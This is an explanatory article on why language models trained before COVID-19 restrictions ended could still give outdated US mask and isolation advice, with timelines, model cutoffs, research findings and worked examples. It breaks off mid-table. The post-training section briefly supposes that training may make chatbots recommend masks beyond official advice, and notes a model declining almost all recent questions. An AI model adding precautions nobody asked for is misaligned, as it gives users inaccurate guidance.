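# Language models trained during the COVID-19 pandemic and their advice after restrictions ended

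## Which pandemic rules ended, when did they end, and which models had already been trained?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large collection of writing that ends at some date. For several widely used chatbots, that date was in 2021 or 2022, when American authorities still required or recommended masks, distancing and testing for COVID-19 in many places. People kept consulting those chatbots after the rules ended, so some of the advice they got may have described rules that no longer existed.

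Suppose in the summer of 2023 a couple planning an indoor wedding in the United States asks a chatbot whether guests must wear masks, and the chatbot's training text ends in September 2021. By then no state had required masks indoors for over a year, so the answer was no, unless the venue, the town or the couple wanted them. In September 2021, the answer depended on whether the guests were vaccinated, how fast the virus was spreading in the county and what the state or city had ordered. A chatbot that relies only on its training text has support only for the 2021 answer.

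### Where a model's last date comes from

A language model predicts which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over the whole collection of training text and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its predictions. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company used two trillion tokens for this stage of the model. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, people demonstrated good replies and compared alternative ones, and the company used both to steer ChatGPT's model.

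Most of what a chatbot can state about the world comes from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, and the averages were about equal. The report also notes that GPT-4 does not learn from experience, so a model like it does not retain news of a repealed rule from past conversations with users. Somebody has to train it on newer text or supply the news along with the question.

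A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. This date is approximate. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, but Meta used some post-training data from as late as July 2023. OpenAI says most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, but a small amount is more recent. A model's reliable knowledge can also end well before the stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, a later OpenAI model, ended in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024.

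### Mandates, guidance and social norms

The couple's question could be about law, official advice or manners. A mandate is a rule with legal force, such as an order to wear a mask on a train, while guidance is official advice without that force. A social norm is what people in a group commonly do and expect of one another, whether or not it is required or officially advised. In the United States, mandates, guidance and norms on masks all changed between 2020 and 2024, but seldom at the same time, so "the rules" did not end on a single day.

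### From the first recommendation to the summer of 2021

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended on 3 April 2020 that the general public wear face coverings. CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) applied to public places where people could not easily keep their distance, such as grocery stores and pharmacies, and called the coverings an "additional, voluntary public health measure". Mandates came from states, counties and cities, and in early 2021 the federal government added two. An executive order of 20 January 2021 covered federal staff and buildings. CDC's *Order* on public transport, which took effect late on 1 February 2021, covered planes, trains, buses, taxis, airports and stations, and applied to both vaccinated and unvaccinated passengers.

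Vaccination led to the first easing of restrictions. On 13 May 2021 the CDC said that fully vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most indoor places. Two weeks earlier it had still recommended that they wear masks in all indoor settings. Miller and Balsamo (2021), in *CDC eases guidance on indoor mask-wearing*, listed exceptions, including buses, planes, hospitals and prisons, and noted that businesses had no sure way to tell who was vaccinated.

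The loosening lasted less than eleven weeks. On 27 July 2021, citing the more contagious delta variant, the CDC advised vaccinated people to mask again in indoor public places, but only in counties with "substantial" or "high" transmission. *A Guide to the CDC's Updated Mask Recommendations* (2021), from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, puts the threshold for "substantial" at 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week or 8% of tests coming back positive. About two-thirds of US counties were at or above that level on 29 July. The status could change from day to day, as it did in Washington, D.C., which went from moderate to substantial and back to moderate on successive days. The CDC still advised unvaccinated people to mask in indoor public settings everywhere and recommended masks for everyone inside schools. For a model whose training text ends in September 2021, the July guidance is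 the last major change in federal mask advice.

### The endings of 2022

On February 25, 2022, the CDC began basing its mask advice less on positive tests and more on the strain on hospitals. *Healthy Americans can stop wearing masks in areas with low COVID-19 impact* (Johnson and Stobbe, 2022) reported that the new system put more than 70% of Americans in counties where healthy people could go without masks. By the old measure, more than 95% of counties still had substantial or high transmission that week. Cases were falling, but the advice changed suddenly because the CDC had changed the measure. A chatbot that repeated the July 2021 guidance to the wedding couple in 2023 would have sent them to look up a transmission level that the CDC no longer used for mask advice.

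Mask requirements had already ended in most of the country in the weeks before the CDC changed its guidance, as Johnson and Stobbe noted, and the CDC's advice for ordinary indoor spaces was not binding. Oregon and Washington state dropped their indoor mandates on 11 March 2022, and Hawaii became the last state to do so at 11:59 p.m. on 25 March, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hawaii to lift last US state mask mandate by March 26* (2022). Mitropoulos (2022), in *Every state has now moved to end universal indoor masking requirements*, reported that Hawaii's education department was still requiring masks in schools and that the public schools of Washington, D.C., had yet to decide.

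On 18 April 2022 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Tampa, voided the transport mask mandate. Two of her grounds were that the mandate exceeded the authority of US health officials and that the CDC had failed to justify it properly (Anderson, 2022, *Florida judge overturns CDC mask mandate for planes, other public transit*). The Transportation Security Administration dropped the requirement the same day (Larson, Rutherford and Schlangenstein, 2022, *U.S. stops enforcing mask rules on planes after judge's ruling*).

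In the notice announcing that its mask order was no longer in effect, the CDC said it "continues to recommend" masks in indoor public transportation settings. Its page *Wearing Masks in Travel and Public Transportation Settings* still carried that recommendation in a copy archived on 19 December 2022, eight months after the ruling. A chatbot would have been right to tell an airline passenger that month that masks were recommended, but wrong to say they were compulsory. That error was easy to make because the official page still included the text of the old order below the notice, with the statement that passengers "are required to wear a mask over their nose and mouth".

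### The end of the emergency, and what outlasted it

The public health emergency was a separate legal declaration, which the Trump administration made in January 2020 and the health secretary had to renew every 90 days. *The End of the Covid-19 Public Health Emergency* (Leonard and Alexander, 2023) reports that hundreds of health care regulations depended on it by the time it ended. It expired at the end of the day on 11 May 2023.

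Two days earlier, the Department of Health and Human Services had set out what would change (HHS, 2023). Private insurers would no longer have to cover COVID-19 tests without charge, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would stop paying for over-the-counter tests. The department would lose its express authority to make laboratories report test results, and waivers that had helped hospitals expand their capacity would lapse. Vaccines stayed free, and people could still get treatments such as Paxlovid as before, although the department warned that costs might change once the government stopped buying them. Emergency authorisations for tests, vaccines and treatments remained valid, and most of Medicare's telehealth arrangements continued through December 2024.

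The statement does not mention masks. All state mask mandates and the transport order had already ended before May 2023. A chatbot that told the couple "mask mandates ended in May 2023" would have given them the right practical answer, but the date would have been more than a year late for every state.

Advice for people with COVID-19 changed later still, on 1 March 2024, when the CDC issued common guidance for COVID-19, flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus). The agency had previously recommended at least five days of isolation, followed by further precautions. Under the CDC's *Respiratory Virus Guidance Update Frequently Asked Questions*, people should stay home until they have gone at least 24 hours with their symptoms improving overall and no fever, without taking fever-reducing medicine. For the next five days they should take added precautions, such as wearing a mask, keeping their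 distance, improving air quality or testing. The time at home can be shorter or longer than five days and does not depend on a negative test. The guidance is for the general public and does not change the separate rules for health care settings.

The CDC justified the change by citing wider immunity, effective treatments and a fall of more than 75% in weekly hospital admissions since the January 2022 peak. Some experts objected. *CDC shortens official COVID quarantine guidance* (Santhanam, 2024) quotes one of them, the epidemiologist Saskia Popescu, warning of "over-simplification". Oregon had adopted a similar policy in May 2023 and California in January 2024, so for some months the correct answer to "how long do I stay home?" depended on the state.

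The federal order on masks in government buildings formally lasted longest, though most Americans had stopped wearing masks long before it ended. President Biden revoked it on 12 April 2024 in an order published in the Federal Register as *COVID-19 and Public Health Preparedness and Response* (2024). That was eleven months after the emergency ended and more than two years after Hawaii dropped the last state mask mandate.

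### What people did

Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on COVID-19 risk and the country's response to health emergencies* gives survey results on how often Americans wore a mask in stores and other businesses over the past month. About a year into the pandemic, 88% said all or most of the time. The share was 61% in January 2022 and 4% in October 2024, when 80% said they rarely or never wore one.

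Masking declined unevenly between the parties. When Pew last asked the question in 2022, 42% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans masked all or most of the time. Both shares are well below the January total, so they must come from later that year. By 2024 they had fallen to 6% and 2%.

Pew did not repeat the question in 2023, when the wedding couple would have been asking, but the news site Axios and the research firm Ipsos ran a related poll that year. Axios' *America's COVID-free summer mindset* reported that in May 2023 56% of Americans never wore a mask in public, and that 62% agreed the pandemic was over, up from 46% in February. A guest who came unmasked that summer was therefore doing what most people did. Pew's question was about wearing a mask most of the time in stores, and the Axios/Ipsos figure is for never wearing one in public, so the two results should not be read as a single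 trend.

Part of the masking norm survived for people who were ill. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 43% of respondents called it extremely or very important for someone with cold-like symptoms to wear a mask in crowded settings. In addition, 36% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans did not know the current guidelines for a person who gets COVID-19, which are a natural thing to ask a chatbot about.

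### Which endings each model could have covered

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 (Windows Central, *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate*, 2023), seven months after the transport mandate was voided. The training text for its model, GPT-3.5, ended in September 2021, as did most of the text for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. That text could cover the loosening of rules in May 2021 and the partial reversal in July, but only GPT-4's small amount of later data could cover the endings of 2022.

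OpenAI then moved the cutoff date forward, but outsiders found the change hard to follow. In September 2023, people on the company's forum noticed that GPT-4 in ChatGPT now had a cutoff of January 2022. In the thread, *New knowledge cutoff date*, one user reported that it correctly described the comedian Bob Saget's death in January 2022, while others who asked about that month were told that its knowledge ended in September 2021. On 8 November, Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT knowledge cutoff dates extended* (2023) reported the new official cutoffs as January 2022 for GPT-3.5 and April 2023 for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2024, a university guide, City Tech Library's *What are Chat GPT's Limitations?*, still gave January 2022 as ChatGPT's cutoff.

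OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives the version sold to software developers a cutoff of 1 September 2021, rather than the chatbot's January 2022, and OpenAI lists the same September date for two dated releases of the model. The two versions may have differed, or the documentation may have been out of date. The difference hardly matters for mask rules, because none of the rules discussed here ended between those dates, and in January 2022 the first Omicron wave was at its peak and most Americans were masking in stores.

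Web pages collected between 2017 and 2020 made up 82% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), so most of its text came from before the vaccines and the loosening of restrictions they brought. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, is the earliest model here whose pretraining text could cover both the end of the state mandates and the transport ruling. For Llama 3, *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a cutoff of March 2023, before the emergency ended, for the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and December 2023, after it ended, for the version with 70 billion.

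| Model | Stated cutoff | Available from | Latest development its text could cover | First ending after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with the original GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | November 2022 | Masks again for vaccinated people in many counties, July 2021 | State mandates, early 2022 |
| GPT-4 | September 2021, with a little later data | March 2023 | Same | State mandates, early 2022 |
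| ChatGPT with the updated GPT-3.5 | January 2022 | November 2023 | First Omicron wave | State mandates, early 2022 |
| Llama 2 | September 2022, with some tuning data to July 2023 | July 2023 | Transport ruling, April 2022 | Emergency, May 2023 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | March 2023 | 2024 | Notice in February 2023 that the emergency would end | Emergency, May 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2023 | November 2023 | Same notice | Emergency, May 2023 |
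| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | December 2023 | 2024 | End of the emergency, May 2023 | Five-day isolation advice, March 2024 |

The notice in the table is a letter of 9 February 2023 in which the health secretary told state governors that the emergency was due to end. A model with a cutoff in March or April 2023 could have learned only that the end was planned.

Models with old training cutoffs also stay in use for a long time. In June 2026, more than four years after the last state mandate ended, OpenAI still offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, who can build new chatbots on it. Users of these chatbots may be unable to tell that the model's training data ends in 2021.

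## Why would a model treat a lapsed rule as current?

GPT-3.5's early training cutoff is enough to explain outdated mask advice. Newer models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo were trained on text from after the last state mandate ended, so the cutoff doesn't explain why one of them might still describe a mandate as current. Possible causes are the large amount of text about the rules, old web pages that stayed online after the rules ended, a tendency to answer from older knowledge, and post-training that favours cautious replies. The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from studies of news events, Wikipedia pages and sports results rather than COVID-19 advice.

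### When the text ends before the rule does

A model trained only on text written before a rule's repeal cannot know about the repeal. Experiments can show how abruptly a model's knowledge stops and how it answers questions about later events. For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz chose 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A second model scored the replies from 0 to 2 against the correct answers, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

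One release of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 1.40 on events up to mid-September 2021. Its score dropped after that, as OpenAI's stated cutoff would predict, and dropped again on 9 April 2022. After the second drop, it declined to answer 54% of the questions and attempted the rest, despite the instruction. The second drop came after the last state mandate ended in March 2022 and nine days before the court ruling on transport masks. If the model saw a little text from those months, that text may have included some reports of states ending their mandates, even though the stated cutoff would rule this out.

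A question about a news event often contains a date or an unfamiliar name, which may lead a model to decline. "Do wedding guests have to wear masks indoors?" contains neither. In a similar case, the Lodz researchers indirectly asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Its answer cited older, less protective American standards without any caveat that they might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. This is a single exchange, and it compares an American standard with a European limit, so it is only a loose parallel to a repealed mask order, but it shows that a model can answer an ordinary health question with old rules and give no warning.

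### The volume of text about the rules

A model should be more likely to repeat a statement that appears very often in its training text than one that appears rarely. The pandemic produced a huge amount of text. Krawczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 26 million headlines with their short descriptions from the archived front pages of 172 news sites in 11 countries, going back to 2015. They counted an item as COVID-19 news if it contained one of a few keywords, which in English were "coronavirus", "covid", "lockdown", "quarantine" and "pandemic".

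A keyword search found COVID-19 in 1,135,561 of the 4,477,867 items from January to mid-October 2020, or 25.3%. On American sites the average was 25.9%, compared with 15.3% for Donald Trump in an election year. The keywords produced few false matches. When the researchers applied them to 21.7 million items from before 2020, only 7,375 matched, mostly reports of lockdowns prompted by guns.

The method misses articles that mention the pandemic only in the body of the text, so counts based on whole articles are higher. The Economist's *The Biggest Story Ever?* (2020) found "covid-19" or "coronavirus" in just under half of that year's articles in both The Economist and the New York Times. The share also varies by outlet. Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020) put it at almost 75% for leading American news sites at the peak in late March, but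 32% for state-level outlets between February and September.

Much of this coverage was about the disease rather than the rules. Krawczyk and colleagues also searched the COVID-19 items for narrower subjects, including masks, distancing and testing. In English-language outlets, the three most common were cases (9.3% of COVID-19 items), lockdown (8.6%) and death (8.1%), so masks, distancing and testing must each have been less common, at least in headlines and descriptions.

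These shares only roughly indicate what a model was trained on. Developers use web pages, books and computer code as well as news, and they filter and weight the material in ways that a count of front pages cannot capture. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which the difference is large. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, removed New York Times articles from its recent releases over copyright concerns. C4, a popular training collection, comes from a single crawl in April 2019 and so contains nothing about COVID-19.

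Training text would be most skewed towards the old rules if people wrote less about the end of a rule than about its start. Interest in the pandemic faded while many rules were still in force. In *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S.*, Joseph, Horne and colleagues (2021) tracked 310 local American news outlets from April 2020 to February 2021 and collected 757,053 articles. Coverage of masks and distancing peaked in the first few months. After adjusting for cases and deaths, the researchers found that COVID-19 coverage fell by 3.2% each week.

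Coverage on national television declined in much the same way. In January 2021, RealClearPublicAffairs' *The Three Phases Of Covid-19 Television News Coverage* (2021) reported that mentions of distancing and masks had faded since the November election. *Understanding COVID-19 News Coverage using Medical NLP* (2022) found that CNN's live blogs about the pandemic peaked in March 2020 and had become rare by late 2021.

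News that restrictions were ending in 2022 then competed with news of the war in Ukraine. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage, reported in *How Is The Covid-19 Pandemic Being Covered On Television News?* (2022) that mentions of the pandemic on four channels had been falling since about 24 December 2021. A later post, *Television News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline*, describes a sharp drop when Russia invaded Ukraine. The CDC relaxed its mask advice on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began.

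Two changes to the CDC's mask guidance in 2021 allow a more direct comparison. The GDELT Project's *How Have Masks Been Covered On Television News?* shows that mentions of masks rose only briefly in April and May, around the time the CDC told vaccinated people they could stop wearing them. Mentions stayed high through July and August, when the CDC asked many of the same people to start again. But the delta variant was spreading that summer and would probably have kept masks in the news anyway.

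Attention did not fade at the same speed everywhere. *A topic among others*, a study of 18 interviews with Finnish journalists, notes that local journalists in Spain remained interested through 2020 and 2021. More importantly, none of these counts separates reports of a new rule from reports of its end, so the idea that endings produced less text is a conjecture. It is also hard to test by counting keywords, because an article about the end of a mask mandate also contains the words "mask mandate".

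### Old pages that stay online

Public notices usually state a rule in the present tense, and many do not say when it will end. One example is the CDC's travel page, which kept the text of the transport order after the order was voided. Any hotel, school or event organiser that had copied such wording onto its own site would have had to remove it separately.

Cheng and colleagues studied how leftover text of this kind affects a model, using Wikipedia rather than health advice. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted the opening of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best, which is the date its knowledge of that source actually reflects.

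The training text for RedPajama, a family of openly documented models, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the RedPajama model was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia pages from around mid-2019. Researchers searched the training text and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many had come in through Common Crawl, because a 2023 crawl still picks up copies of pages from as far back as 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The makers of another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but Wikipedia text still got in from other sites that had copied it.

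One comparison comes close to showing that the number of copies is the cause. The Pile, an older training collection, deliberately includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia, a model trained on it, has a sharp effective cutoff in that month. A second version of Pythia, trained on the same collection with duplicates removed, has an earlier and less distinct cutoff. Without the extra copies of the 2020 text, the older versions from the web had more influence.

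The mismatch affected pages that people keep rewriting. When the researchers repeated the test with New York Times articles, which change little after publication, the models' knowledge ended at about the same time as their web crawls. Official guidance is more like Wikipedia, since an agency revises the same page many times and other sites keep the earlier versions. But Cheng and colleagues did not test government pages. They also measured a model's familiarity with a page's wording, and a model may be very familiar with an old version without using it to answer a question.

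A model's knowledge can also decline in stages. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 in *LLMLagBench* on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The end of the public health emergency in May 2023 and the new isolation advice of March 2024 both fall in the middle period, and the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions about that period. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such partial cutoffs may come from separate stages of training.

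That interpretation calls for some caution. More than a dozen of the models in the benchmark, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023. Those companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month by chance. They may have used the same web data, or the questions may get harder from that point on.

### Newer knowledge that goes unused

A model may have learned that a rule ended and still give the old answer. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this possibility with 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables that list something by year, such as competition winners. The questions gave no date (for example, "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?"), and each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers found 185 of 200 sound when they checked a sample by hand.

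The researchers compared each reply with the correct answer for every year and scored the overlap in words, with 100 as a perfect match. The largest version of Llama 2 scored highest against the answers for 2019, although its training text runs to September 2022. It scored 19.8 against the answers for 2021 and 17.2 against those for 2022. Its score rose to 55.9 when a reply could match the answer from any year. Part of that increase is due to chance, because a test question had about 17 different answers over the period. Even so, the model often gave an answer that had once been correct.

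To test whether the model had already learned the newer answers, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further, on 5,000 questions with the correct answers for 2022. They chose questions for which the model had already come closest to the right answer in ten attempts. The examples did not mention the year. The model's score for 2022 then rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%, on 9,000 other questions from different Wikipedia pages.

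The fine-tuning examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have learned most of those answers in pretraining. Two checks support this. The model did not improve more on test questions that closely resembled the examples, and fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not make it more current. Two smaller versions of Llama 2 also improved, one from 13.0 to 20.5 and the other from 10.4 to 17.6. But even the larger model, with a score of 27.9, still got most of the 2022 answers wrong, so unused knowledge explains only part of the problem.

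Zhao and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because people have had less time to write about recent ones, though they did not examine the training data. Mask rules would fit that explanation. By September 2022, people had been writing about mask mandates for more than two years, but about the end of the last state mandate for only six months.

The comparison is limited because Wikipedia tables contain clear facts that change on known dates, whereas mask rules differed between counties and mixed law with advice and custom. Also, Llama 2's best year was 2019, when there were no COVID-19 rules, so a preference for 2019 would lead a model to say that nobody needs a mask. The finding predicts outdated mask advice only if the preference for older text also holds within text about COVID-19, which begins in 2020, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether it does.

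### A worked example: 900 passages against 100

An example with invented numbers shows how these causes could combine. Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 passages about masks in indoor public places. Masks are required in 900 of them and no longer required in the other 100. The passages are otherwise alike, so nothing else in the wording favours one answer.

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the actual next word. If it gives "required" the probability p, the average penalty over the 1,000 passages is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). This is smallest when p = 0.9, the share of passages that say "required". A chatbot that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would tell nine out of ten people that masks are required, and one that always picks the most probable answer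 would tell everyone that they are.

Duplicates alone can produce this majority. If the 900 passages were 90 texts that each appeared ten times, removing the duplicates would leave 90, slightly fewer than the 100 passages with "no longer required."

Suppose 900 passages state an old mask rule and 100 report its end. Half of each group is dated, with the rule dated 2020 or 2021 and its end dated 2022. If a user asks, "As of June 2022, are masks required indoors?" and the model sets aside the passages with the wrong date, it discards 450 of the 900 that state the rule. The other 450 have no date, and nothing in them shows that they are out of date. They still outnumber the 100 passages that report the rule's end, of which 50 are dated 2022 and 50 are undated.

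The answer now depends on the weight, w, that the model gives to an undated passage relative to one from the right year. The probability of "required" is 450w / (450w + 50 + 50w). If undated passages count in full (w = 1), it is 82%, so adding the date has barely helped. The two answers are equally likely when w is one eighth, and the probability of "required" falls to zero only if the model ignores undated passages completely.

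| Situation | Weight for "required" | Weight for "no longer required" | Probability of "required" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date in the question | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| No date, and the text ends before the repeal | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| No date, with nine of every ten old copies removed | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Question dated 2022, undated passages count in full | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Question dated 2022, undated passages count one eighth | 56.25 | 56.25 | 50% |
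| Question dated 2022, undated passages ignored | 0 | 50 | 0% |

A date in the question doesn't help a model whose text ends before the repeal, because the model has no newer passages. And if the wedding couple put "2023" in their question to a model with text up to September 2022, no passage would match that year. The model would have to assume that the latest rule in its text still applied, and we can't tell from the passage counts whether it would.

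Real models also respond to the source, the wording and the rest of the conversation, and they do not count passages in this way. *Set the Clock* shows that including a date in the prompt has a partial effect. Without any fine-tuning, adding the words "As of year 2022" raised Llama 2's score for 2022 from 17.2 to 24.4, and adding the date 2021 raised its score for 2021 from 19.8 to 25.3. Most of the answers were still wrong in both cases. Leaving out the date and showing the model five sample questions with answers from 2022 produced a higher score for that year, 27.6. A model can therefore pick up the intended year from context, but a person asking about masks is unlikely to supply such context.

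### Caution learned in post-training

Post-training could also add a bias. If the people who compared replies for ChatGPT's training tended to prefer replies that recommended a mask over replies that said there was no need for one, training would make mask recommendations more common. They might well have had that preference, since an unnecessary mask is a small inconvenience, while false reassurance could make someone ill. The resulting tendency could persist after the official advice changed.

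Post-training is the least supported of the explanations. Good evidence shows that it affects how a model deals with time, but that evidence is about refusals and recent facts. In *LLMLagBench*, a Mistral model declined almost every question about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong, while a version that other developers had trained further guessed much more often. A model's learned description of its limits can also differ widely from what it knows. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off.

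Ordinary post-training does not seem to make a model more current either. Zhao and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. It scored 16.2 on the answers for 2022, slightly below the original Llama 2's 17.2. Neither study measured whether post-training makes health advice more cautious.

The wording of a reply offers some clue to the cause. A preference for caution could explain why a chatbot recommends a mask at a wedding in 2023, but not why it says the law requires one. Old training text is the more likely source of that error.

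## What is different about a norm that rose and then fell?

Older models are usually more outdated, but a model trained only on text from before the pandemic could describe the mask habits of 2024 better than a model trained on text from early 2021. Very few Americans wore a mask in a shop in 2019, most did in early 2021, and few did in 2024.

### How models normally age

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. The model without recent text had a perplexity 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap was wider for later articles. Making the model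 bigger did not solve the problem, and a smaller model with recent text could beat one 60% larger without it.

How much old training text lowers a model's performance depends on the task. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from one period and tested it on text from others. Over five years, its score for identifying a politician's party from a tweet dropped by as much as 40 points out of 100, while its score for guessing the rating in a restaurant review dropped by as little as 1. They fitted a straight line to each task's results and found a loss of 7.7 points per year for the party task and 0.3 for the reviews. A straight line suits a subject that drifts in one direction, so it would poorly describe mask wearing, which rose and then fell between 2019 and 2024.

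Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, also found a steady decline from year to year, but a seasonal pattern from month to month. They fine-tuned a small model on each of 58 months of news from 2012 to 2016 and tested every version on every month. Each version did best on its own month but also did relatively well on the same month in other years, so a nearer date was not always a better match.

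In another experiment, researchers averaged the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model for 2012 and for 2016. The combined model predicted news from the years in between better than either the 2012 or the 2016 model. That makes sense if language moves gradually from one state to another. The same method could hardly recover the mask wearing of early 2021 from models of 2019 and 2024, because few people wore masks in either year.

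### The error formula

Let n(t) be the share of people who follow a norm at date t. If a model's advice reflects date e and somebody uses it at date t, its error is:

n(e) − n(t)

The result is positive when the model overstates how many people follow the norm and negative when it understates how many do. If a norm only spreads or only fades, a model with older knowledge can never be more accurate than one with newer knowledge. If the norm rises and then falls, the older model can be more accurate, because the norm passes through the same level twice.

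Pew Research Center (2025) lists all eight results for its question about masks in stores. The table applies the formula to someone using a model in October 2024, when 4% of Americans wore a mask all or most of the time. The 2019 figure is an assumption, because Pew first asked the question in June 2020.

| Date the model reflects | Share masking all or most of the time | Error in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
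| 2019 | About 0% (assumed) | 4 points too low |
| June 2020 | 65% | 61 points too high |
| August 2020 | 85% | 81 points too high |
| November 2020 | 87% | 83 points too high |
| February 2021 | 88% | 84 points too high |
| August 2021 | 53% | 49 points too high |
| January 2022 | 61% | 57 points too high |
| May 2022 | 30% | 26 points too high |

Up to February 2021, the more recent a model's knowledge, the larger its error. After that the error shrinks, but not steadily. The error is 8 points larger for a model reflecting January 2022 than for one reflecting August 2021, because more people were wearing masks during the first Omicron wave.

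The 2019 model is nearly right by accident. In February 2021, its answer would have been 88 points too low. It could give the wedding couple a sensible answer in 2024, but its training text would contain nothing about COVID-19, so it could not help a guest who had just tested positive. Llama 2's answers to undated questions matched 2019 best, and if the same were true of its answers about masks, it would also be nearly right by accident.

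The error also depends on when people use the model. A model that reflects February 2021 would have been 35 points too high in August 2021, 27 points too high in January 2022 and 58 points too high in May 2022. The error would have shrunk between August and January because people had gone back to wearing masks.

### What the formula assumes

The formula gives each model a single date, but real training text comes from many dates. A model trained on equal amounts of text from 2019 and February 2021 would estimate mask wearing at 44%, which is 40 points too high for October 2024 and wrong for both earlier dates.

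The results also depend on what counts as following the norm. If people who masked "some of the time" are included, the share in October 2024 rises from 4% to 18%. The February 2021 model is then 76 points too high and the January 2022 model 61 points too high. The 2019 model is 18 points too low, so it looks much less accurate than before.

The most important assumption is that a model's advice reflects how common a behaviour was. The model might instead repeat official guidance, which often differed from what people did. It might also lean towards what it learned in training to treat as ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) found such a tendency in several fields, including public health.

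The project page *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked 15 models for the average value, the ideal value and a single example for each of 500 concepts, such as hours of television watched per day. The examples tended to differ from the average in the direction of the ideal. The researchers also invented an activity called "glubbing" and gave a model 100 examples of how long people did it, with an average of 45 hours. When they attached better grades to the higher numbers, the model's own examples went up, although they hadn't asked it to aim for a good grade.

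If a pull of this kind adds b points to a model's answer, the error becomes n(e) + b − n(t), so even a model with fully current knowledge would be wrong by b points. For masks, b could be positive or negative. The pull grew with model size and with training to follow instructions, so it may affect chatbots more than plain text predictors.

### Testing the assumption on Twitter

If advice tracks how common a behaviour is, the text a model learns from should track it too. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, offer a way to check. They trained a model on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones, saving each version. To sample ordinary conversation, they searched for tweets containing very common English words at five-minute intervals. They excluded retweets, advertisements and the most active 1% of users, who were likely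 to be bots.

These models are trained to predict hidden words in text. Given a sentence with one word hidden, a model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap. Its top answers show which words people tended to use in similar sentences in the training text. Researchers call the hidden word "masked", a term unrelated to face masks.

One of the test sentences was "I keep forgetting to bring a ___." The table shows each version's three most probable words for the blank, next to Pew's figure for regular mask wearing in quarters that had a survey.

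| Last tweets in training | Three most probable words, in order | Masking all or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | bag, purse, charger | No survey |
| April–June 2020 | **mask**, bag, purse | 65% (June) |
| July–September 2020 | **mask**, bag, purse | 85% (August) |
| October–December 2020 | bag, purse, charger | 87% (November) |
| January–March 2021 | purse, charger, bag | 88% (February) |
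| April–June 2021 | bag, charger, lighter | No survey |
| July–September 2021 | charger, bag, purse | 53% (August) |
| October–December 2021 | bag, lighter, charger | No survey |

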